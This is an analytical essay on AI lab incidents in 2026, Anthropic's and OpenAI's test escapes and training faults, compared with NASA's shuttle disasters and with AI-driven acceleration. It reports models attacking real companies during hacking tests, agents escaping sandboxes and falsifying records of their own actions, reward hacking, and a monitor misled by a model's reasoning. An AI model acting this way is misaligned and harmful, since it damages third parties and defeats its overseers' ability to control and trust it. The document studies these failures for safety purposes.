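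The model did respond when the evidence was unambiguous. After reading an explicit statement that the system was live and on the public internet, it never went ahead by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish the software instead. A reminder of which systems were within the exercise also helped. Without one, the model never stopped. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since reading it.

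These results support both diagnoses. The model's behaviour was itself a problem, because a well-aligned model would not need such a blunt warning. But the original instructions set no limits, and adding some would have taken almost no effort. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to state in every prompt what the model may and may not access. The reminder's effect weakened, which suggests that one line at the start of a 30-hour run would not be enough.

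The other models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 assumed that it was allowed to attack the real company, and did this much less often in reruns with hints that it wasn't. The internal research model checked whether the internet was real but drew the wrong conclusion. It stopped when it discovered its mistake, but it carried on in most reruns, so stopping may have been luck.

Anthropic also rebuilt parts of the incidents as simulations and gave them to several models. In a hacking exercise with no solution inside the permitted area, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did something similar about 30% of the time. All three models had the same faulty exercise, so the fault can't be the whole explanation. The exact rates are less reliable, because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly saying that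 the environment was simulated.

Tests using a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack suggest that the failure began in training. None of the eight ordinary Claude models that Anthropic tested attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit faulty tasks attacked in 38% of runs. This fits OpenAI's finding that rewards for cheating had shaped its agents, though Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

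### What isolation would have prevented

Anthropic still believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. This is almost certainly right, since the models would have had no way to reach the companies they attacked. The open connection was therefore necessary for the harm, but it may not have been the main cause, because the harm also required a model that would attack and a decision to run without filters that would have blocked at least three of the four incidents.

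The decision to leave the safeguards off also made the missing checks more serious. Anthropic admits that it relied largely on one protection, the configuration of the environment, and that it should have had a process for verifying that a sandbox was sealed. Going ahead was a choice if those in charge knew that nobody was checking, but a lapse if they assumed that the partner had checked. Anthropic describes a misunderstanding between the two companies, which makes a lapse more likely.

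From early April, Anthropic had been working broadly on its defences, and it moved about 150 product engineers onto security, reliability and privacy. But Anthropic says this work did not cover tests of its models, especially those run by outside partners. This is useful evidence for the operational view, because it shows that a company can make security a priority and still leave some of its work unchecked.

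The Hugging Face incident shows the limits of isolation as a remedy. OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet, but the agents got out through previously unknown flaws. Anthropic's models didn't need to find a way out because their internet connection was already open. A routine check could have caught Anthropic's mistake, but to prevent the escape from OpenAI's sandboxes, staff would have had to find an unknown flaw before the agents did or design the system so that one flaw was not enough to get out.

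Monitoring has limits too. Anthropic gave the transcripts to an existing monitor that reviews a model's work after the event. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions Mythos 5 took, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing real was at stake. When researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. The search of 481 million transcripts could in principle have a similar weakness, since Claude reviewed the ones the first scan picked out. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught these behaviours reliably.

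### A test with the internet left on

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also tested Mythos 5 on hacking tasks without the usual safeguards, but it gave the model internet access on purpose. Even so, the model took actions that the institute had not authorised in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic confirms that the access was deliberate and that the model took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

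No one had left a connection open by mistake, so a better network check would have changed nothing. The test is therefore evidence against the idea that incidents of this kind are just configuration mistakes. The model's confusion about whether it had internet access cannot explain what happened either, although Anthropic suggested that such confusion had contributed to its own incidents.

The test also shows that access alone doesn't lead a model to misbehave, since 112 runs contained no unsanctioned action. The rate of runs that did, about 8%, isn't comparable with the six runs that Anthropic found among 141,000 transcripts in its first search. Many of those transcripts may come from tests where the model never reached the internet, and Anthropic was looking for break-ins, while the institute counted any unsanctioned action.

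The institute chose to allow internet access, but this was not a leadership choice in the sense used here, because its staff don't run a developer. A defender of the operational view could add that testers who allow access should be able to halt a run as soon as the model oversteps. Anthropic's new rules for partners follow this approach by requiring a monitor that can end the exercise. They also forbid internet access unless a test needs it. The rules leave open how dangerous a model must be before testers should not connect it at all.

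### How far these incidents can settle the question

The companies involved wrote most of the record, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has much reason to conclude that its leaders were moving too fast. OpenAI says in its report that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) interprets the same report more harshly, saying that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. Anthropic's revised diagnosis is somewhat more credible because it was less flattering than the first, but both versions were about the test environment and the model, not the people who decided to run the tests.

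The outside investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not cover the subjects that would best separate a leader's choice from a lapse: how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked and how OpenAI handled the incident. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and agreed with the company on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They had so much material that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran some of the attacking agents, to analyse it. They did not catch the model lying but could not rule it out.

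METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It gives investigators an initial eight weeks, which can be extended, access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and permission for staff to share confidential information. METR's later publications on Anthropic deal with other matters. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's August risk report. Anthropic could veto publication but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that a METR report of 5 November is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents.

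The sample is also skewed towards hacking tests, where developers remove safeguards, set difficult problems and keep detailed records. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. Anthropic's wider search is somewhat reassuring about its own models because it covered much more than hacking tests and found nothing else as serious.

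A less obvious bias favours the operational view. An open connection or a stolen password leaves a trace that an investigator can find, and it happens on a particular day. A decision to train a more capable model sets off no alarm and appears in an incident report, if at all, as background. Counting incidents will therefore tend to turn up lapses even if choices matter more. (The bias could run the other way for thefts of model weights, since a skilled thief might leave no sign.)

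None of these cases came close to a catastrophe, and the causes of a small incident may differ from those of a large one. Anthropic found no sign that its models had coordinated with other agents, pursued goals beyond their task or tried to escape oversight. OpenAI's agents did coordinate on a large scale. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined also contained small tests in which agents falsified the record of their own actions. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people.

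## Do lapses follow from the pace that leaders set?

If leaders knowingly set a pace at which staff can't do the work properly, many apparent lapses began as leadership choices, so the two explanations partly overlap. An analyst using Paté-Cornell's method would then move those lapses to the paths that require both a leadership choice and a lapse. The number moved would depend on how haste causes mistakes and whether people make fewer of them when they slow down.

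### How work drifts towards an accident

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997), written by an engineer who had spent decades on safety in hazardous industries, is one of the best-known accounts of this. It describes work as taking place inside three boundaries. Beyond the first, work costs so much that the business fails; beyond the second, it takes more effort than the staff can keep up; and beyond the third, it is no longer safe.

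Instructions can't cover everything, so people have some freedom in how they do a job, and they keep trying small changes. Managers encourage cheaper ways of working, and staff find easier ones themselves. Both pressures push work towards the limit of what is safe. Each change can look sensible, and an organisation may discover where that limit was only by crossing it.

Backup protections can hide the drift. A worker who skips one of several protections sees no harm from it. Someone in another department may already have skipped a second one for an equally sensible reason, and neither knows what the other did. Rasmussen concluded that layered protections tend to decay wherever the pressure to cut costs dominates.

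He illustrated this with the ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. A shipyard had added heavy equipment, trucks carried excess loads and the company let too many passengers on board, which all made the ship less stable. Operations managers had moved it to a port with a different berth, which changed the docking procedure, and they put the crew under time pressure. Each group was trying to do its own part cheaply, and none could see how its decisions combined with the others'.

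Rasmussen thought that preventing the final mistake in such a case would only delay the accident, because another mistake would very likely trigger it later. If that holds for AI companies, closing one open connection removes the latest trigger, but the same pressure keeps producing others.

Rasmussen's evidence came mainly from accidents, including Zeebrugge, Chernobyl and the gas leak at Bhopal. He did not compare them with companies that faced the same pressure and had no accident. A simulation in *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift, so the mechanism is at least coherent. But a simulation can't show how many real accidents begin this way.

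### A launch schedule without a rival

Hendrycks and colleagues use the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 to argue that disasters can happen without competitive pressure. The space race had largely ended by then, but seven people died when a rubber seal called an O-ring failed in one of the booster rockets. On this reading, the disaster supports the view that catastrophes start with operational lapses.

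The sociologist Vaughan reconstructed the decisions from records in the US National Archives and found plenty of pressure, but from a different source. *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (Vaughan, 1997) traces it to a bargain with Congress. After the Moon landings, NASA won approval for the shuttle only by promising that it would largely pay for itself by carrying satellites and people into space like a bus. The income depended on the number of launches, so keeping to the schedule became essential to future funding. After the fourth flight, senior officials declared the shuttle "operational", meaning the test period was over. From then on, engineers could no longer interrupt the schedule for tests to find out why a part was behaving oddly.

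NASA's leaders therefore created time pressure even though they had no rival to beat. An agreement between competing AI companies might likewise leave much of the pressure in place, because they would still have to satisfy investors and meet revenue targets.

Vaughan's best-known idea is the "normalization of deviance", in which people come to regard a departure from the design as normal because nothing terrible has followed from it. The engineers had not expected any damage to the O-rings. When they first found some, they analysed it and judged it acceptable because a second ring would take over if the first one failed. That judgement became the precedent for the next flight, on which they accepted a little more damage. By mid-1985 the rings were eroding on every flight, and the engineers took the regularity as a sign that they understood the problem.

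On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, wanted to stop it because of the cold. They gave themselves until 8:15 p.m. to prepare their case, since a decision before 12:30 a.m. would spare NASA the expense of filling and then emptying the fuel tank. To save time, they divided up the charts and never reviewed them together. In the finished set, they advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), but they included data suggesting that the rings would hold at 30°F and data showing problems at 75°F. NASA managers attacked the argument, and four Thiokol managers overruled the engineers.

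Nobody had ordered the engineers to hurry, but they were used to working to deadlines and worrying about cost, so they set a deadline themselves. Their haste spoiled the argument that might have saved the crew. This is one of the clearest historical cases of pace causing a lapse.

Vaughan calls the launch decision a mistake rather than misconduct. NASA's managers followed every launch rule, and if they had thought the morning unsafe, they could have waited for the afternoon, when the forecast was 40 to 50°F. She rejects the popular story that they knowingly risked the crew's lives to stay on schedule.

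NASA's leaders chose the schedule, but they may not have known how it affected decisions about the O-rings. In *System Effects*, a later chapter on NASA's two shuttle disasters, Vaughan notes that the presidential commission on Challenger accepted that top officials did not know how serious the O-ring problem was. Under the standard set out earlier, they would have to have known about this kind of failure in this part of the work to have chosen the risk. So the pace helped cause the disaster, but it is doubtful that NASA's leaders chose the risk.

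### The second shuttle

After Challenger, the commission had told NASA to fly only as often as its resources allowed. NASA's leaders therefore had less excuse in 2003, when the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing another seven people. Insulating foam from the fuel tank had struck its wing during the launch. According to Vaughan, who worked on the staff of the Columbia investigation, the investigators gave NASA's organisational failings as much weight as the foam.

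According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA was over budget and behind on the International Space Station in 2001, and it staked its credibility with the White House and Congress on completing the station's core by 19 February 2004. By late summer 2002 delays had piled up but the deadline had not moved, so NASA had to prepare and launch ten flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the deadline. Staff worked through the winter holidays to recover lost time, did more tasks in parallel and cut back some tests.

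When the board asked whether the pressure had become excessive, senior managers said it had not. Lower-level staff said it had, and that some colleagues feared for safety. The board found that the evidence supported the staff. It did not object to ambitious schedules in themselves, and thought they were often a sign of a healthy institution.

In October 2002, a shuttle's tank lost foam from the same area that later shed the piece that hit Columbia. Managers had classified earlier known losses from that area as anomalies for engineers to resolve, but not this one. They asked for a cause and a remedy, but set the deadline after the next launch and then postponed it until after Columbia's.

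The board quoted the physicist Richard Feynman, who had served on the Challenger commission and had already described this process. He argued that when engineers can't keep up with a launch schedule, people adjust the safety criteria so that flights can leave on time, often with arguments that seem logical. He thought this left the shuttle with roughly a one per cent chance of failure per flight.

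NASA could have learned very little about such a risk from past success. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before Challenger. If each flight had a 1% chance of disaster, 24 safe flights in a row would happen about 79% of the time. Even at 4%, they would happen about 38% of the time. An AI company that has run risky tests for a year without serious harm can likewise learn little about the risk from that record.

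The 2004 deadline can't explain everything that went wrong. Debris had struck the shuttle on every flight since the programme began, so NASA had grown used to it long before anyone chose the date. Some failures also had no obvious connection with hurry. For example, NASA did not notice two of the seven known foam losses from that part of the tank until the board asked it to review the launch images. The schedule probably mattered most in the last few months, when managers had a fresh warning and put off dealing with it.

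The board also held the White House and Congress responsible for the strain on NASA's budget and schedule. This report doesn't count them as NASA's leaders because, like investors in an AI developer, they didn't run the organization. But outside pressure like this can make leaders' choices much harder.

### Anthropic's spring of 2026

Anthropic's account of its training in spring 2026 is the best evidence that pace causes lapses at AI companies too. A reinforcement learning (RL) environment consists of a task, the tools for doing it, and a way of scoring the result. A faulty environment can teach the model to cheat.

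By spring, Anthropic was producing RL environments faster than ever, and faster than its systems could vet them. Automated tools reviewed every environment before and during training, but a person had to rule on each one they flagged. Faults began to appear faster than staff could filter them out or fix them.

Anthropic had already had a warning in February, when a version of Claude Mythos Preview in training began leaving notes for "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that had never mentioned a reviewer. It also added excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments so that the model would not learn the same habits again.

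Staff later found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Anthropic works hard to avoid this because people read the chain of thought to find out what a model is doing, and training on it could teach the model to hide its real reasoning. The immediate cause was a set of misconfigurations. While tracing them, staff found other problems in messy code that had built up over time.

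In April Anthropic began a freeze of about a month on all changes to its production training environments. Engineers rebuilt the underlying software to a common specification, with new protections against training on the chain of thought. The environments' builders tested and repaired them, and each repaired environment had to pass a new review before returning to training. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments then in use for reward hacking, broken tasks or misconfiguration.

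Some of these problems are better evidence about pace than others. Anthropic itself says that production outpaced vetting, which ties that problem directly to pace. Hurried engineers often leave messy code, but Anthropic doesn't say that hurry caused the chain-of-thought errors. There is no figure from a slower period to compare with the 10%, and a team that stops work to look for faults will find more of them whatever its pace was.

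Anthropic also doesn't say who set the rate of production or when senior people learned that vetting had fallen behind. If leaders knew by February and kept up the pace until April, they accepted the risk for those weeks. If they learned shortly before the freeze, the backlog was a lapse and the freeze was a good decision.

Some reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training for longer. Similarly, people at NASA stopped treating repeated O-ring damage as a warning. But the reviewers may have been responding to too many actual false alarms. Anthropic is making warnings harder to dismiss and is also trying to make them more accurate.

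To see how much faulty training environments could matter, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its own environments that it knew models could exploit. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, tampered with its own reward and gave advice on making bioweapons to satisfy an automated grader. It had not misbehaved to the same degree before this training. Ordinary training at a hurried company would probably have a weaker effect because a smaller share of the environments would be faulty. But a backlog in vetting could still change how a model behaves, and every later lapse in containment is more dangerous if the model has learned to cheat.

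### Does slowing down help?

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed parts of their work several times in 2026, for different reasons.

| When | What the company stopped or delayed | For how long | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic: changes to its RL environments | About a month | Faults had outpaced vetting |
| Summer | OpenAI: some training | Two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face |
| Summer | Anthropic: higher-risk RL on unreleased models | Several weeks | Its models' break-ins during tests |
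| September | OpenAI: training of its most advanced models | Until it had additional safeguards | Another escape |
| November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | To improve security and alignment |

The April freeze is the strongest evidence that slowing down helps. It gave staff time to repair known faults, and Anthropic suspects that its work on the environments prevented worse incidents in the summer, though nobody can know what would have happened without the freeze.

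Such a pause might not be enough. Suppose a company's teams build 100 environments a week and its staff can vet 80. After 16 weeks, 320 are waiting. A four-week freeze lets the staff clear them all, but if the teams then go back to building 100 a week, the backlog will reach 320 again in another 16 weeks. To make the improvement last, the company has to build fewer or vet more. Anthropic rebuilt its review process during its own freeze, so it may have done more than clear the queue.

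At NASA, the pressure returned after the reforms that followed Challenger. The agency had replaced managers, changed its rules and promised to put safety ahead of the schedule, and its funding and safety staff grew at first. Vaughan recounts that budget cuts then reduced the safety staff again and moved more of their work to contractors, while the space station brought back deadlines. Rasmussen thought a safety campaign works only while it keeps countering the pressures of ordinary work, and a one-off pause has the same weakness.

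Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, raises the same objection. In Nolan's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026), Adler welcomes the summer pauses as a first step but asks for predictable pacing that outsiders can verify at every leading company, instead of case-by-case decisions.

Anthropic's security drive in the spring is stronger evidence against relying on a slower pace. In early April, Anthropic concluded that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. It reassigned about 150 product engineers and took researchers off pretraining and RL, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work. But the drive still missed the tests that outside partners ran.

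The drive included blocking outbound connections from Anthropic's own computing clusters by default. The same setting on its partner's machines would have prevented the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July. So the company had already applied the right precaution to its own systems, but had not made sure that it covered the tests.

OpenAI's experience supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. After the Hugging Face attack, it introduced monitoring that should alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and pause the activity automatically if they don't resolve the alert in that time. Another agent escaped in September, only weeks after the August pause. The two-week pause may have been too short, or OpenAI may have spent it on the wrong repairs. The pause may still have prevented other escapes, which people outside OpenAI would never hear about. Vaughan similarly argues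 that the successes of the reforms after Challenger are hard to see once people know about Columbia.

### The six-week delay

All of those pauses followed some sign of trouble, but Anthropic describes its latest delay as a precaution. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company wanted time to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, and he said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable.

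Anthropic's leaders are trying to prevent lapses by delaying the training of its latest model. The model's weights don't exist yet, so nobody can steal them while staff improve security. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. Nobody can judge the results before January.

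Outsiders may struggle to judge them even in January. In the comments on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and moved on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a false claim this public. In the critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside saw the original start date or will see the new one.

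The same post contains some evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic had already told prospective investors in an October filing that it had put off pretraining a model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft, and a false statement in that filing would carry legal risk. Anthropic also warned in the filing that safety measures could slow its progress relative to rivals and reduce its revenue. It kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November, so the delay had not yet reduced what it had to sell.

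Six weeks is a long time in a race where, according to Amodei, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but it is less impressive compared with the speed of Anthropic's own progress. WPXI reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Suppose an advance that used to take a year now takes six months. Adding six weeks makes it about seven and a half months, which still leaves security and testing staff far less time than they had before.

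Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. He is mainly concerned with how long researchers need to learn to align superintelligent AI. Preventing lapses may take much less time, since staff could repair a badly configured server in a day.

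### Lapses that more time would not prevent

Haste matters most when people know that a check is necessary but don't have time to do it properly. Anthropic's staff knew that they had to vet their environments, Thiokol's engineers would normally have reviewed their charts together, and NASA's managers had asked for an explanation of the lost foam. In each case people already knew that the work was needed, so a slower schedule would probably have helped. Vaughan adds that NASA did stop flights for obvious dangers such as a cracked fuel duct. NASA put the schedule ahead of ambiguous problems, which the shuttle seemed to be surviving.

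Extra time helps much less when nobody realises there is anything to check. A month's delay would not have closed the open connection in Anthropic's tests unless someone had used the month to ask about it. The previously unknown flaws that let OpenAI's agents out are an intermediate case, because more time would have given staff a better chance, though no guarantee, of finding them first.

Some carelessness would exist at any pace. In Rasmussen's account, one pressure comes from managers and the other from people's own tendency to look for easier ways to work. The raters in OpenAI's 2019 research probably took an easier way when they checked summaries mainly for copying. Leaders can make such shortcuts more tempting by demanding more work.

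Repairs can also cause faults. In 2019, OpenAI's researchers accidentally flipped the sign of the reward while cleaning up their code, which is the kind of work that a pause gives people time to do. A company that rebuilds its training software during a freeze still needs to test the new version carefully.

For lapses that nobody is looking for, Rasmussen recommended making the limits of safe operation visible and letting people practise near them. He thought this could be safer than keeping a large margin, which tends to shrink under pressure. Anthropic's new rules for testing partners are similar. Before an evaluation, the partner should have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, under close supervision and without internet access, and should confirm that each task has a solution. These checks take some time, but leaders contribute mainly by making somebody responsible for them.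 A company could slow down a great deal without assigning that responsibility and, judging by the spring security drive, would probably keep missing the same kind of fault.

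## Does the answer depend on how fast AI capabilities grow?

The failures of 2026 were recoverable. Anthropic discovered the open connections in its test environments, changed its rules for testing partners and carried on. A developer can learn from its failures this way only while its models are too weak for one failure to be catastrophic, and how fast capabilities grow determines how long that period lasts.

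To illustrate how much the time could matter, suppose a developer holds one safety review a month, and each review removes 10% of the remaining lapse rate. If the developer takes 24 months to get from today's models to ones that could cause a catastrophe, its lapse rate falls to 0.9²⁴, or about 8% of where it began. If it takes three months, the rate falls only to 0.9³, or about 73%. The faster developer's lapse rate would be about nine times as high with equally dangerous models, and it would need another 21 months of reviews to catch up. To reach 8% in three months, each review would have to remove 57% of the remaining lapse rate instead of 10%.

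AI might make reviews faster too. If the developer could fit 24 equally good reviews into three months, it would lose no reviews to the faster takeoff. But that would require safety work to speed up as much as capability work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that safety took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development (R&D) in one week of July 2026. Anthropic calls this a conservative estimate and notes that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing power. That kind of research may also be the hardest to speed up with AI.

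### Why a fast takeoff strengthens both views

A fast takeoff would probably begin with AI doing much of the work of building better AI, often called recursive self-improvement. Leaders decide how much of this work to hand over, and that could be their most important choice, because staff may have few chances to correct a mistake once AI does most of the work.

The argument assumes that leaders know AI progress could escape their control and that they can slow it. Anthropic's leaders do know this, since the company's *When AI builds itself* warns that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control. In a May review, METR (2026) also criticised the company's February risk report for missing the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before automating all of it. If a takeoff surprised everyone during an ordinary training run, it would be hard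 to say that leaders had accepted the risk.

A fast takeoff also supports the operational view, because it makes the first serious lapse decisive. An open connection that would have taught staff a lesson one year could lead to disaster the next. The argument holds only if careful work would have prevented the disaster, which Yudkowsky doubts.

When both assumptions hold, a fast takeoff mainly raises the risk of catastrophes that require both a reckless leadership choice and an operational lapse. Preventing either the choice or the lapse becomes more valuable, but we can't tell from speed alone which matters more.

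A slow takeoff gives one developer time to learn, but also gives others time to catch up. Suppose that after the 24 months in the example, four rivals have equally dangerous models. If they have learned as much as the first developer, the five together have a lapse rate of about 40% of the first developer's starting rate, which is still lower than the 73% for one developer after three months. If the rivals began with the same lapse rate as the first developer and have learned nothing, the combined rate is about 408%. The benefit of a slow takeoff therefore depends on whether lessons spread. A developer can publish what went wrong in its tests, but this helps only if rivals' leaders act on it.

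### Whether early failures teach anything about later ones

People who believe that humanity gets only one try would reject the example. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* defends this position, which it associates with Yudkowsky and fellow alignment researchers Nate Soares and John Wentworth, though it cautions that they may frame it differently. Its central claim is that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. On this view, when a system gains general intelligence, its abilities jump and its internal workings change. It can then find strategies that no earlier system considered, and safety methods that worked on those systems fail.

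Yudkowsky accepts that people could eventually solve alignment if they could retry after every failure. But he thinks they can't keep retrying, because the first failure with a sufficiently dangerous system would kill everyone.

The essay allows for a period in which an AGI exists but is too weak to overpower anyone. Developers might learn little from it, or even fail to recognise it as an AGI, because older, specialised abilities would still produce most of its behaviour. The period could also be very short if developers discovered the missing ingredient only after building systems with far more computing power than an AGI needs. In that case, a weak AGI could become superintelligent within a single training run. Staff could in principle watch for general intelligence and stop the run as soon as it appeared, but they would need much better tools for seeing what happens inside a model.

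According to the same essay, neither the alignment researcher Paul Christiano nor the staff of the major AI companies shares this view. The alternative is that capabilities grow gradually, with each generation of AI only somewhat more capable than the last. Each generation's failures then resemble earlier ones, and developers can fix many problems while they are still small.

The two sides disagree about speed and also about how far lessons from earlier reviews carry over to dangerous models. A slow takeoff helps only to the extent that they do. In the invented example, if only half the lapses that matter with dangerous models resemble the ones that earlier reviews dealt with, the developer's lapse rate would be 86% of its starting level after three months and 54% after 24 months. If none of them do, the rate would still be at its starting level after 24 months.

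The events of 2026 fit the gradual picture fairly well. OpenAI's agents were leaving each other notes and reaching the internet in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, so a small failure was a warning of a larger one. But this can't refute the one-shot view, which also allows for instructive failures until a system becomes generally intelligent. The argument for a sharp threshold relies partly on an analogy with computing, where a system either can or cannot carry out every possible computation. The analogy shows that some abilities are all-or-nothing, but not that intelligence is one of them.

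### How far AI has sped up its own development

Amodei's claim that progress accelerated in the summer of 2026 has since received some outside support. METR studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and estimated that the company's pace had roughly doubled. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the estimate compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and that the true speedup could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's own combined index of tests gave a speedup of 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

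Anthropic had published lower estimates. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the company's September safety report on Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times but did not claim a doubling. The report on a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, estimated about 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express reports that the company finished training three of these between July and October. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump with Mythos and no other change in pace.

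METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the speed-up. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it considered this figure very uncertain. It thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. This supports Amodei's explanation better than the date he gave, since progress had begun to accelerate before the summer.

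The effect may be smaller than it appears. Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on messier work, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated this as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers, and one person's gain doesn't translate directly into a faster company.

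Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate how much coding agents had increased individual researchers' output, based on Anthropic's statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Every economic model he tried implied that the agents had more than doubled it. The result assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagreed with it.

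Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, offers a different explanation for an earlier acceleration. Three of its four measures showed faster progress than a single straight trend from 2023 would predict. The best fit used one trend for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and another for other models. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Their arrival could account for much of the acceleration up to 2025, but it explains METR's result less easily, because reasoning models first appeared during METR's baseline period.

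Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could help others go faster. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold its scaling policy sets for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised a report on where the company stands against that policy.

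If the pace has doubled, the 24 months in the invented example become 12, and the lapse rate falls to 28% of its starting level instead of 8%. That would be a serious loss of learning time, though a much smaller loss than in a three-month takeoff.

### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

A company can double its pace once without starting a runaway process. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues even if the number of human researchers and the amount of training compute stop growing. Their basic condition is

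*a* + (*b* × *c*) > 1.

If algorithms become 1% more efficient, meaning that they need less computing power to reach the same ability, the rate of further improvements changes directly by *a*%. The value of *a* is usually less than 1, because people find the easiest ideas first. The efficiency gain also makes AI *c*% more capable, and each 1% of extra capability raises the rate of further improvements by *b*%. When *a* + *bc* is above 1, a 1% efficiency gain raises the rate of further improvements by more than 1%, so growth keeps accelerating.

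With invented values of 0.5 for *a*, 0.6 for *b* and 0.5 for *c*, the sum is 0.8. AI is helping with research, but progress will gradually slow unless the company adds people or computers. If AI becomes twice as useful to researchers, raising *b* to 1.2, the sum is 1.1 and the acceleration sustains itself. A fairly ordinary improvement in AI could therefore take a developer from slowing progress to self-sustaining acceleration.

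Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close the industry was to self-sustaining acceleration in September 2026. They calculated that a one-point rise on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on reports from engineers, their rough estimate of the actual gain since coding agents arrived was about 9%, well short of the threshold. But they also found ample evidence that this figure had been rising, so they did not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

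Several things could slow the growth of AI capabilities. AI agents might lack the judgement to choose good research questions, which would make human researchers the bottleneck. Developers could also run short of data or of computing power for experiments. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion and changed its view several times during the investigation.

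Cunningham and colleagues point out that the acceleration could also be narrow, with AI improving quickly at AI research tasks but less at other valuable work. This would limit its economic effects, but not necessarily the safety risks. Hacking, like much AI research, gives quick and clear feedback on whether an attempt has worked, while judging whether a model has good intentions does not. A narrow acceleration might therefore make models better at breaking out of sandboxes without making them much easier to align.

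For now, people still run Anthropic's R&D. The company rates AI's role in that work from zero (no involvement) to five (full autonomy). At level four, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while people oversee it. Business Today reports that the share of work at this level rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, but no measured area had reached level five.

Even so, human oversight is already thin. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and its research and engineering agents made more than a billion decisions. An automated monitor blocked more than 21,000 of them, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and passed about 50 high-priority cases a week to people. If the monitors miss a new kind of failure, few people are in a position to notice it.

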